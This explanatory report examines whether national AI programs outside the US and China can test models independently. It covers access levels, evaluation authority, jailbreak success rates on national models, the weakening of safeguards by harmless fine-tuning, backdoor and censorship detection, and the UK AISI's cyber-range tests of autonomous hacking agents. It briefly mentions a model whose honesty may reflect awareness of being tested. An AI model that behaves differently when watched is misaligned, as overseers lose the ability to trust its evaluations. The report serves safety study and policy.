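# Whether National AI Programs Outside the United States and China Build Their Own Safety Research Capacity

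## What independent safety research capacity consists of

National AI programs are government efforts to build a country's own AI capability. Dozens of governments outside the United States and China fund national models, meaning language models that a state backs or a country presents as its own. Politicians often call them "sovereign" models. About a dozen governments also run a safety institute, a government-backed body that tests advanced AI or studies its risks, whatever its official name. An international network founded in November 2024 links many of these bodies. The network's best-practice guide, NAAIMES (2026), lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

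Safety research capacity is the ability to find out how an AI system fails or causes harm, and to work on preventing it. A country can have much of this capacity and still lack independence. The systems that most need study are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a few American and Chinese companies own nearly all of them. These companies decide who may test a model before release and how much of its inner workings testers see.

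### Middle powers

Most of the countries in question are middle powers, a term that scholars of international relations have never agreed on how to define. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, define an AI middle power by its place in the AI economy. It hosts no frontier developer, so it cannot regulate a model at the point of creation, but its market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some say over how developers deploy their models and what they have to demonstrate. Schwab and colleagues dropped an earlier usage, which covered the most advanced economies outside the United States and China, because it leaves out Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample, and Brazil and Chile, which are legislating ahead of several G7 members.

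On this definition, a country hosts a frontier developer if a company headquartered there has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53. The classification relies on published outside estimates as of 30 July 2026. France and Canada are boundary cases, because Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train and release general-purpose models but fall below the threshold. One large training run by Mistral could take France out of the group of countries without a frontier developer. French regulators would then have a frontier developer in their jurisdiction, but the training run would not make the state's own testers any better equipped.

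The United Kingdom is harder to classify because Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has its headquarters in London but an American owner. Britain would not count as a middle power if laboratories were classified by location. Ownership seems the better criterion, because testers need access to the model and Google decides whether to grant it. By that criterion, Britain is a middle power with an unusually deep pool of researchers.

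### How developers make a language model, and where adaptation starts

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in a text. In pre-training, developers run an enormous amount of text through the model and gradually adjust the parameters to improve its predictions. Most of the model's general knowledge comes from this stage. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

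Further training uses a smaller, more selective set of material, such as extra text in a particular language or example instructions paired with good answers. Safety training is the part that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests and otherwise behave as its developer intends, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Before release, the developer usually adds filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs.

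A national team that builds a from-scratch model does the pre-training itself. This need not be expensive if the model is small. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) describes InkubaLM, a model with 0.4 billion parameters from the South African company Lelapa AI. Its main body of training text has 2.4 billion tokens in five languages. Lelapa trained it on eight processors that Microsoft provided through free credits. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so one pass through that text takes about 6 × 10^18 operations, or about one 17-millionth of the California threshold.

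Most teams that want a capable model therefore download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can run and modify, and train it further. This saves most of the cost, but the adapting team rarely knows exactly what text the original developer used. A model's capabilities are set in training, as Schwab and colleagues point out, and every system built on it inherits them. The adapting team can add local knowledge and new refusals, but it cannot easily remove what the base model has learned, and its own training may weaken the original developer's safety behaviour. The original developer's test results are therefore not enough to establish how the adapted model behaves.

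### Levels of access

What testers can learn depends heavily on what they can touch. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access to a model into three levels:

- With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities (the odds the model assigns to each possible next token), and lets testers train the model further on their own data.
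- White-box access opens up everything, including activations (the internal signals as the model processes text) and gradients (which show how a small change to each parameter would alter the result).

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it. For a closed model, the developer decides how much access outside testers get, how long they have, and how much to disclose about training data and safeguards. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which is enough time to run existing tests but usually too short to design new ones or rerun those that fail.

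Developers have reasons to limit outside access to their models. Log-probabilities can let an outsider work out details of a model's architecture, and a leaked list of weaknesses in a safety filter would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think that technical and legal safeguards from other industries can probably handle most of these risks, for instance by letting testers query a model's internals through an interface while the parameters stay on the developer's servers.

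### Evaluation, red-teaming and alignment research

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how safely it behaves. Testers pick a risk, write tasks that stand in for it, run the tasks repeatedly, and score the answers by hand, by a fixed rule, or with an automated judge (another model). The work requires engineers, someone who knows statistics, and people who know the subject, such as virologists or native speakers of Kiswahili.

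The computing bill can be small. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group, used about 20 processor-hours in total for a study of speech recognition in two African languages, according to Adan and colleagues. Testers of a closed model need hardly any hardware because the model runs on the developer's machines, but they pay by the token. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, warns that grants without money for model access may leave university groups testing older, free models.

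Black-box access is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, since one success proves it. A failure is harder to interpret because the model may lack the ability, its safety training may have produced a refusal, a filter may have blocked the answer, or the testers may have prompted it badly. To tell these apart, testers can use a version of the model without safety training, switch off the filters, or read the model's raw reasoning. Log-probabilities also help because they give the odds of a rare answer directly, while black-box testers would have to sample repeatedly. With a closed model, only the developer can provide this access.

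Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail or cause harm. It requires security specialists and people who know how local fraudsters or extremists write. That local knowledge can give a small country an advantage over a laboratory in California. Manual attacks take little computing power, but automated searches for attacks take much more. Testers of closed models also need the developer to tolerate their work, since it may suspend accounts that repeatedly request dangerous material.

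Even a skilled red team cannot test every possible input to a model. Charnock and colleagues report that black-box methods, which examine only inputs and outputs, have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). White-box attacks, which directly alter a model's internal states or parameters, have exposed dangerous capabilities that black-box tests missed. This matters to developers who adapt a base model, because a few thousand clean answers in Hindi or Korean are very weak evidence that the base model has no backdoor.

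Alignment research is work on making models pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. It is the most demanding of the three. It needs researchers who can design training experiments, who are scarce everywhere, and enough processors to train models repeatedly. It also needs white-box access, preferably with the training data and saved versions from different points in training, because researchers are studying how training shapes behaviour.

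Researchers cannot tell why a model behaves well from its inputs and outputs alone. A model may give honest answers because it learned to be honest, or because it learned to recognise a test. Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rates of deception may have partly reflected awareness of the test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them. A middle power can do real alignment research on open-weight models without anyone's consent, but much of the value of that research depends on how far the results apply to larger closed models, which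 is still an open question.

Even the best-placed outside testers cannot provide full assurance. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The fair comparison for a national institute is therefore with what American nonprofits can do today, which is also limited.

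### Who holds authority over a test

A national program can have staff, processors and access while someone else makes the decisions. Adan and colleagues built a framework to show this, with four dimensions: power, access, adequacy and independence.

Power over an evaluation consists of design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority is the power to decide what the evaluation tests and how testers score the results. Within design authority, setting the rules (what counts as harm, which metric to use, which automated judge to use) is distinct from contributing tasks or translations under rules that others have set. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing power, data, funding and model access that the evaluation needs.

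Access covers who is eligible to use the model, for how long, and with what right of renewal. It also covers whether evaluators run the model themselves or work on outputs that another body produced. Adequacy depends on both technical rigour and fit with the place the results are supposed to describe. Independence means evaluators can use their own judgement and publish without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. Independence also requires the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and an institution that lasts.

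The two kinds of authority can combine in four ways. Suppose a country's officials worry that chatbots give farmers deadly pesticide advice in the local language.

- A foreign institute sends over its own list of harms and a marking guide. Local staff translate the prompts and mark the answers, while the foreign institute runs the models and leads the report. This is extractive collaboration: the local side holds neither kind of authority.
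- Local toxicologists decide what counts as deadly advice, write the tasks and publish the results, but they run everything on free credits from the company whose chatbot they are testing. When the credits run out, so does the project. Adan and colleagues call this dependent innovation.
- The country's institute runs its own pesticide tests on its own processors, using open-weight models, and publishes what it likes. It has four employees and cannot keep up with new releases. It holds both kinds of authority and is short of resources, which makes it a case of constrained independence.
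- The institute has a fine computing cluster and good model access, and spends the year running tests that a partner abroad designed. Nobody tests for pesticide advice. This is execution without design.

More credits would help the toxicologists for a few months, but they would not help the translators in the first arrangement, who need a say in which harms are included and how scoring is done.

Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve African projects from 2022 to 2025, and only two reached high independence: Sunbird's study and SAfriSenti, a South African university project on sentiment in tweets. Both had design and infrastructure authority. Projects with only design authority never got above partial independence. Adan and colleagues concede that some of this follows from their definitions, since being able to run and repeat tests is part of their definition of independence.

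Hardware was not always the obstacle to a larger role in research. A Barcelona team used a single consumer-grade graphics card to train a model that reads fetal ultrasound scans, yet the hospitals in five African countries that supplied scans had no documented part in the design or analysis. Adan and colleagues found a similar division of labour in the joint tests of the international network, whose members are mostly rich countries. Their evidence comes from documents, so it does not show whether countries chose their roles or had to accept them.

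Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource while it lasts, but a cloud company's free credits as partly the evaluator's at best, because the company can withdraw them. Their treatment of grants looks generous because a foundation can decline to renew one, although a finance ministry can also decline to renew its funding.

### A minimum standard, and a test for every case

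The nearest thing to an agreed floor for outside testing is AEF-1, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, issued in December 2025. Its full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need:

- technical access that suits the question, which means open-ended querying at the least and ideally the model's internals
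- enough computing power for exploratory and repeated testing
- enough time for a thorough assessment
- autonomy over scope, methods and the presentation of results

Evaluators must be open about their methods and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer must not control them organisationally or financially.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes the conflict rules because the checklist question on employment covers only staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. Someone who left the company last month, or who is negotiating a job there, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard does not address evaluators' incentive to protect their future access to models. This may be the most serious gap for a government institute, which will want to test the developer's next model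 and whose staff know that the developer decides whether they can.

Adan and colleagues raise a different objection, that AEF-1 presupposes an evaluator who already has access, and that most of the organisations that drafted it had the infrastructure to comply. The speakers listed on Transluce's launch page, *AI Evaluator Forum*, came from American universities, research groups and government. None of the eight evaluations with an African evaluator documented all of the standard's conditions, although few academic evaluations anywhere would.

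More recent proposals would strengthen evaluators' access but still depend on the developer's agreement. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) called on frontier companies to give resident outside evaluators the same access as their own highly privileged employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling access rights before a review begins, so that a developer cannot narrow them once evaluators start to find problems.

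A national program has independent safety research capacity if the body responsible can choose what to test, run the test, repeat it, publish the results and continue its work without another party's permission. Adan and colleagues use a similar criterion for independence.

An institute can often do some of these five things but not others. With its own processors and an open-weight model, it can do all five for as long as its budget lasts. With a closed model, it may choose and run a test freely after release but be unable to repeat it, because the developer has replaced the version it tested.

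An evaluator's freedom to publish can also be partial. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, extensive non-public data and kept the right to redact any of it from the published text. METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the review's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Freedom to publish does not ensure that an evaluator can continue its work. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it has relied on access and tokens from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. If they stop providing these, METR can be sure of testing only what is already public.

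A safety institute can lack independence from its own government as well as from a foreign company. If one ministry funds both a national model and the institute that tests it, the institute may need that ministry's permission to publish a bad result.

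## How national models are built and how they fare in safety tests

Slightly more than half of the national models with a known origin are adapted from existing models, and the rest are trained from scratch. Two organisations that published counts in 2026 disagree widely on how many national models exist but roughly agree on this split.

*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists about 63 government-backed AI model projects outside the United States and China as of June 2026. Developers name the base model they started from in 25 projects and train their own in 21. In at least 17 or so, they have not disclosed where the model came from.

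CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) counts a project only if it has documented government backing and a government has contributed money or other resources, worth at least $250,000 if the budget is public. CNAS labels a model as trained from scratch if the project trained a new set of base parameters. It sorts the others by the kind of further training the developer describes, so the labels depend on what developers disclose.

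Counterpoint Research, a market research company, counts 170 active models in more than 80 countries and classes 56 percent of them as adapted, according to Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index*. Counterpoint Research's *Sovereign AI LLM Research Report* (2026) describes a framework of 19 variables, grouped under build, ownership, language and application. Counterpoint's count includes privately developed models, such as Cohere's in Canada, which helps explain why it is nearly three times CNAS's. In Western Europe, 59 percent of the models were built from scratch, whereas adapted models make up nearly 80 percent of activity in Africa and Central Asia, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Middle East Leads Global Sovereign AI Race, UAE Tops Counterpoint Index*.

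Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, is by far the most common base and appears in 14 of CNAS's 25 projects. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) lists Chile's Latam-GPT, Indonesia's Sahabat-AI and Taiwan's TAIDE among the models built on it. Chinese bases were rare before 2025. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 Alibaba's Qwen models had appeared in projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates.

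### Why more governments are training their own models

The number of from-scratch projects more than doubled between the end of 2024 and June 2026. CNAS puts their share at about 40 percent of all model projects, a new high, but its own totals (21 of 63) give a third. The higher figure may exclude some projects of unknown origin.

It is also unclear whether the growth continued in 2026. Chavez, who co-wrote the index, counted 17 from-scratch projects in the January data, plus 4 that combined their own training with someone else's base model. The June total of 21 represents no change if it includes the mixed projects, or an increase of four from-scratch projects if it excludes them.

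CNAS attributes the trend to governments' fear that foreign suppliers will cut them off. Chavez adds that the supply of good open-weight models may be shrinking. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company's Muse Spark model was not suitable for open release in its current form, after internal reviews found that, before safeguards, its chemical and biological capabilities crossed Meta's "high risk" threshold. Alibaba has also signalled that it will keep more of its models closed. A government that would have adapted Llama or Qwen might decide that training its own model is more reliable.

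This explanation is plausible for the next few years, but it cannot account for much of the growth so far, because most of the from-scratch projects began before Meta changed course. It does have a small precedent. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore's SEA-LION team trained its first models from scratch partly because Llama's original licence barred commercial use, and switched to adapting existing models once better licences appeared.

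None of the from-scratch models is close to the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion.

### Cultural knowledge and safety in eight national models

In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025), Chae, Kim and colleagues at Seoul National University ran what they believe is the first cross-national comparison of sovereign models. They presented it at EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology. They found no agreed definition of a sovereign model, so they wrote their own. Under this definition, a model's developers had to be mainly domestic, usually with ties to a national AI agenda or public funding. The developers also had to use local training data and present the model as a national alternative to the dominant English-centred ones.

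The study covers ten models from six countries, all dating from 2024. Eight are national models, and the other two, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, are American baselines. Two of the national models are Chinese, and the other six come from France, South Korea, Thailand and Sweden. Thailand's Typhoon and the Swedish model, which Chae and colleagues call Nordic-Llama3, are adaptations of Llama 3.

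To test cultural knowledge, the researchers assembled 787 multiple-choice questions in English, French, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Norwegian. They drew on naturalisation tests, school exams and civil service exams, and asked each model every question five times. Fifteen native speakers then scored the models' answers to 30 questions about local customs and their continuations of a well-known novel from each country, without knowing which model had written each one.

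The safety test used ten harmful requests on subjects such as crime, abuse and self-harm. The researchers paired each request with each of 75 adversarial prompts from a published collection, for 750 attempts per model. The table shows each national model's accuracy on questions about its home culture, GPT-4o's accuracy on the same questions, and the share of the 750 attempts that produced harmful output.

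| Model | Base | Home-language accuracy | GPT-4o, same questions | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-123B (France) | own | 95.2% | 98.1% | 56.8% |
| Ministral-8B (France) | own | 86.7% | 98.1% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2-72B (China) | own | 85.3% | 81.7% | 61.5% |
| Qwen2-7B (China) | own | 85.3% | 81.7% | 32.3% |
| HyperClovaX (South Korea) | own | 71.7% | 87.6% | not reported |
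| Exaone3-7.8B (South Korea) | own | 44.8% | 87.6% | 36.5% |
| Typhoon-Llama3-8B (Thailand) | Llama 3 | 45.8% | 72.7% | 34.0% |
| Nordic-Llama3-8B (Sweden; tested in Norwegian) | Llama 3 | 61.4% | 95.1% | 70.8% |

Only the Chinese models beat GPT-4o on questions about their own country. GPT-4o is a hard standard for a model with 8 billion parameters, so the two adapted models are better compared with Llama 3, the model they were built from. Llama 3 scored 47.1 percent on the Thai questions and 62.4 percent on the Norwegian ones, slightly better than either adaptation. The extra training produced no measurable gain in cultural knowledge on these questions.

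Typhoon did gain fluency, with Thai graders giving its answers to the customs questions 3 out of 5, against 1 for Llama. The Swedish model lost fluency in Norwegian, scoring 1.3 against Llama's 2.6. Each language had only two graders, and Norwegian is a harsh test of a Swedish laboratory's work, although the model officially supports it.

South Korea's results were better. When the models continued a Korean novel, graders rated HyperClovaX above GPT-4o for cultural fit, 4.7 to 4.3. Exaone was the most accurate of the small models in Korean. But both Korean models advised a guest to wear traditional dress to a Korean wedding, which guests there don't normally do.

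Averaged over all ten models, accuracy was 77 percent in the home language and 65 percent in other languages. With so few models, this gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.108), and the questions were not equally hard in every language. Chae and colleagues conclude that national models often fall short of the cultural claims made for them. The evidence for this is fairly strong for the two adapted models, but for the larger French and Korean models it mostly shows that GPT-4o did even better.

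Typhoon and the Swedish model did worse than Llama 3 in the safety tests. Attacks succeeded 15.6 percent of the time on Llama 3, about twice as often on Typhoon and four and a half times as often on the Swedish model. When the researchers made the ten requests plainly, with no adversarial prompt, Llama produced no harmful answers, Typhoon produced one and the Swedish model produced five. Chae and colleagues argue that developers of national models have often missed even basic safety standards while pursuing cultural fit.

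Adaptation cannot be the whole explanation, because the models trained from scratch were not safer. Mistral's small model had the worst score of all, and Exaone scored slightly worse than Typhoon.

The test's ten requests are too few to rank models with similar scores. Chae and colleagues used a single collection of attacks and report no results by language. They give no safety scores for GPT-4o or HyperClovaX, so there is no closed model to compare with. But Llama and its two adaptations were given the same requests, and a rise from 16 to 71 percent is unlikely to be noise.

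### What an adapted model inherits

Nearly all of an adapted model's knowledge comes from its base model, including anything about poisons or software exploits, because the adapting team usually adds relatively little text. Singapore's developers, for example, trained one Llama model on another 200 billion tokens, after Meta had used roughly 15 trillion.

Developers often release both a raw base model and an instruction-trained version with safety training. A team that starts from the raw version inherits the dangerous knowledge without the refusals. Chae and colleagues compared the Thai and Swedish models with Meta's instruction-trained version, but they did not establish that the two teams started from that version. Some of the missing safeguards may therefore never have been in the models the teams started from.

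Political bias can come from either stage. Southeast Asian developers who used Western base models had to allow for a Western slant, and those who use Chinese ones now have to watch for ideologically filtered views (Taipei Times, 2025). Researchers have traced some of this filtering inside the models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trained the raw Qwen2.5 base model until its internal signals on harmless text matched those of the instruction-trained version. The match carried over to other subjects, but not to topics that are politically sensitive in China. The same procedure on Llama 2 produced no such gap.

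The paper attributes the gap to Qwen's later training. If that is right, a team could avoid much of the bias by starting from the base model, though the paper also reports signs of the same sensitivity in an early DeepSeek base model.

Bias can also spread through distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model persists across languages and passes to models distilled from it. This matters for national programs because Singapore's latest SEA-LION release uses one Qwen model as its base and another as its teacher, according to the model card for AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* (2026).

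Further training can sometimes remove the bias. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, relayed an informal test in which some adaptations of Qwen 2 showed little or no sign of the original model's censorship. A team that adapts a model therefore has to test whether the bias remains.

Hidden flaws such as backdoors are harder to find because the team doesn't know what to test for. White-box access helps somewhat. The method used on Qwen2.5 ranks groups of prompts by how unusual the model's internal activity is in response. Testers don't need to know in advance what the odd behaviour looks like, but they still have to include the right group of prompts.

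### How harmless training weakens safeguards

Training on entirely harmless material can make a model more willing to help with dangerous requests. Earlier research suggests this happens because refusal seems to depend on a small part of the model's internal structure, which ordinary training can shift by accident.

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect across languages in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They generated 1,000 everyday questions and answers in English, checked by hand that none touched on safety, and translated the set into eight other languages, including Hindi, Portuguese and Tagalog. They then trained six small models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on one language at a time. They tested the resulting models with 440 harmful requests, in English and in the training language, and had native speakers review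 the translated requests.

The largest effect was in a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, which complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese after training on the Portuguese set as before. The same model barely changed after training in English. Training in other languages generally made it more cautious in English tests, even as its compliance in the local languages rose sharply, so a team that ran only the usual English test would have concluded that its model had become safer.

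Other models behaved differently. The smallest Qwen model refused more often after training in almost every language, possibly because its general quality had declined. The 3-billion-parameter Llama became more compliant in English whatever the training language, but it became more compliant in the local language only about half the time. General ability was a poor guide to safety, which often changed while scores on a knowledge test held steady.

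National programs mostly use larger models than these, and the changes were smaller in the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models than in the smallest ones. Hawkins and colleagues also trained aggressively, although some drift remained at a gentler setting. On the other hand, national teams train on far more than the 1,000 examples used in this experiment. The fourfold figure may not hold for a particular national model, but the experiment shows that a team cannot predict the effect from the base model's safety record.

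Teams can try to preserve a model's safeguards when they train it further. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that training on mathematics, code and film-review data weakened the safeguards of a Llama and a Mistral model, and that the safeguards weakened more when the data also contained harmful examples. It treats the loss as a kind of forgetting and adapts methods developed to help models retain old skills while learning new ones. A national team could use such methods with its own staff and the model parameters it already has.

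### What developers disclose

Chae and colleagues found no documented safety measures for the Thai and Swedish models. The French, Chinese and Korean developers had published technical reports that discussed safety, but it was unclear whether the work carried over to later versions.

The two big inventories of national models offer little information about safety testing. CNAS records each model's size, languages, training data, computing power, licence, budget and partners, but has no field for safety tests. Counterpoint ranks models on four groups of variables, none of which is about safety, so a model could rank first without anyone having tested it for safety.

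Disclosure of the base model gives safety assessors a limited starting point. Anyone assessing Latam-GPT or Sahabat-AI can look up Meta's safety tests of Llama, though the Thai and Swedish results show how far an adaptation can drift from its base. Malaysia's ILMU, which Lu and colleagues describe as fully home-grown, offers no such starting point. They note that it outperforms global models on Malay-language benchmarks, but these measure its command of Malay rather than how it responds to a request for help with fraud.

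Southeast Asian governments act when a foreign model causes visible harm. Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia's AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models* reports that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines banned xAI's Grok within weeks of the launch of a feature that let users make sexualised images of women and children without consent. Anyone with an account could see that failure, but it is much harder to notice that a model has stopped refusing dangerous requests in Javanese unless someone tests for it.

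The most informative disclosure would be a comparison of how the base model and the adapted one respond to the same harmful requests, in English and in the languages the adapted model is meant to serve. Outsiders can often run this test themselves. By Chavez's count, 43 of the 50 model projects in the January data had released their parameters in some open form or announced that they would.

### Whether adaptation is the better bargain

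Governments can also buy access to a commercial model, and many do. Lu and colleagues, who include leaders of the Singaporean and Swiss projects, describe options ranging from paying a foreign company per token to training from scratch, with greater control costing more. They advise governments with limited money or expertise to adapt an existing open model and concentrate on the later stages of training, including alignment. Defenders of this approach can add that the base model comes with safety work that a small team could never match, and that the savings can pay for testing.

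Adapting an existing model takes far less computing than training one from scratch. Switzerland's Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, took about 6 million processor-hours, while Singapore's adaptation of a Llama model of the same size took about 76,000, roughly one-eightieth as many. Such figures usually cover only the final training run, and earlier experiments can bring the total to as much as four times that. Taiwan's TAIDE, built on Llama 2 and Llama 3, had a budget of $7.4 million, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security.

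The claim about inherited safety work is only partly right. Typhoon was easier to attack than Llama but still did slightly better than Exaone, a model of similar size that its developer trained from scratch. So adapting a model with strong safeguards can produce one that resists attacks no worse than a model built from scratch, even if some of the protection is lost. The Swedish model, however, kept very little of that protection.

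There is no good evidence that the savings go into testing, and a shortage of money doesn't explain why testing is so often missing. Chae and colleagues ran their experiments on consumer and workstation graphics cards and paid each grader with a coupon worth 10,000 won (about $7), so any program that can afford to adapt a model can also afford a test like theirs.

Skilled people are harder to find than money. When Singapore's team began, no high-quality tests existed for Lao or Khmer, so it had to create new benchmarks. Using a model to grade answers is of limited help, because a model that could reliably do this in Khmer would already have most of the language ability the team is trying to build. Private companies can also outbid governments for red-teaming and alignment specialists.

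The best argument for training a model from scratch is that the team learns how to do it. The team also ends up with the training data and saved versions of the model that alignment researchers want. Lu and colleagues warn that countries that put off training models build up "capability debt". Expertise comes from practice, so these countries find it harder to catch up later, even as computing gets cheaper. But Lu and colleagues also think small training pilots and domestically built benchmarks can preserve much of this expertise without the cost of a full-scale model.

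For most countries, adaptation plus a few small training experiments looks like the better use of a safety budget, provided that the team tests its model in the country's own languages before and after adapting it. Those tests would also be useful for checking other models. Neither Singapore nor Switzerland requires its agencies to use the national model for everything, and Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold 88 percent of the business market for access to language models. A team that has written a good set of harmful requests in Khmer can run them on those companies' models too, paying only for the tokens, for as long as the companies allow it.

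## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government's body for testing advanced AI. It is the strongest example of independent safety research capacity outside the United States and China. Its staff design tests for models built by other organisations, study alignment, and fund outside alignment researchers. AISI does not build a national model.

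The government set up AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month as an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It renamed the institute on 14 February 2025 to signal a stronger focus on national security and crime. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten other countries, many of them set up with British help.

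AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so it answers to ministers. In its annual report for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) put AISI's technical staff at over 100 and said they had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The headcount may not have changed much since then, because the AI minister, Narayan (2026), also spoke of "over a hundred" technical experts that October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*.

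AISI's budget was about £66 million a year in January 2026. In October the government promised an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If AISI spends the new money over three years, its annual budget will rise by about 60 percent.

AISI pays less than private companies but has still recruited senior people from them. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined, according to his *Why I joined AISI*. People with that background are hard to replace. Jade Leung, who helped establish AISI, stepped back as chief technology officer for personal reasons at the end of September 2026 and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

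### One test from start to finish

AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it relies on agreements with the major frontier developers to test models before release. It lost that early access for 17 days in autumn 2026 after the White House intervened.

Developers also let AISI switch off their cyber classifiers, the filters that block requests for help with hacking, so that testers don't mistake a blocked request for a sign that the model lacks the skill. The public never gets access to the model without these filters.

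AISI builds its own tests. Much of its cyber work uses ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Specialists spent five months building it with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

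In earlier ranges, the designers planted a route for the attacker to find, but in Zero Energy they tried to leave no way in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's paper on the results, explains that they modelled likely threats and put the design through a security review. A model can therefore solve the range only by finding an unintended weakness, which makes a success much better evidence of real hacking ability. A failure is harder to interpret, because there may be no way in.

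To run a cyber test, staff put an agent (a model connected to tools) in a virtual machine isolated from AISI's other systems. They give the agent a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and it works alone over many steps. AISI's *Incident Report*, on a test in July 2026, gives the fullest public account of this procedure.

AISI ran OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy 12 times, and it broke in every time. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The median cost was $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI ran for comparison, failed every time.

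The test was easier than a real attack because no security team was defending the network and a setup error gave the models a head start. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the error cannot explain why the newer models did so much better. The error still weakens the claim that the newer models could have broken in from scratch.

AISI published its paper and a shorter summary, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), on 1 December. AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber risk. This was useful confirmation, but a weak test of AISI's independence because it agreed with the company.

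AISI shares other findings privately with developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. Keeping a flaw confidential makes sense while attackers could still use it, but outsiders can't tell from that total how serious the flaws were or whether the developers fixed them.

AISI has full control over the design of a test like Zero Energy but controls only part of the infrastructure. It controls the range, but OpenAI supplies the unfiltered model, and AISI could not repeat the test if OpenAI withdrew that model. The published Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models, though AISI expects to test other companies' models in the future.

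### Inspect

AISI's engineers wrote Inspect, a software framework for running evaluations, and released it as open source. An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts:

- a dataset of tasks
- a solver, which sets out how the model should work on them (anything from a single prompt to an agent with tools)
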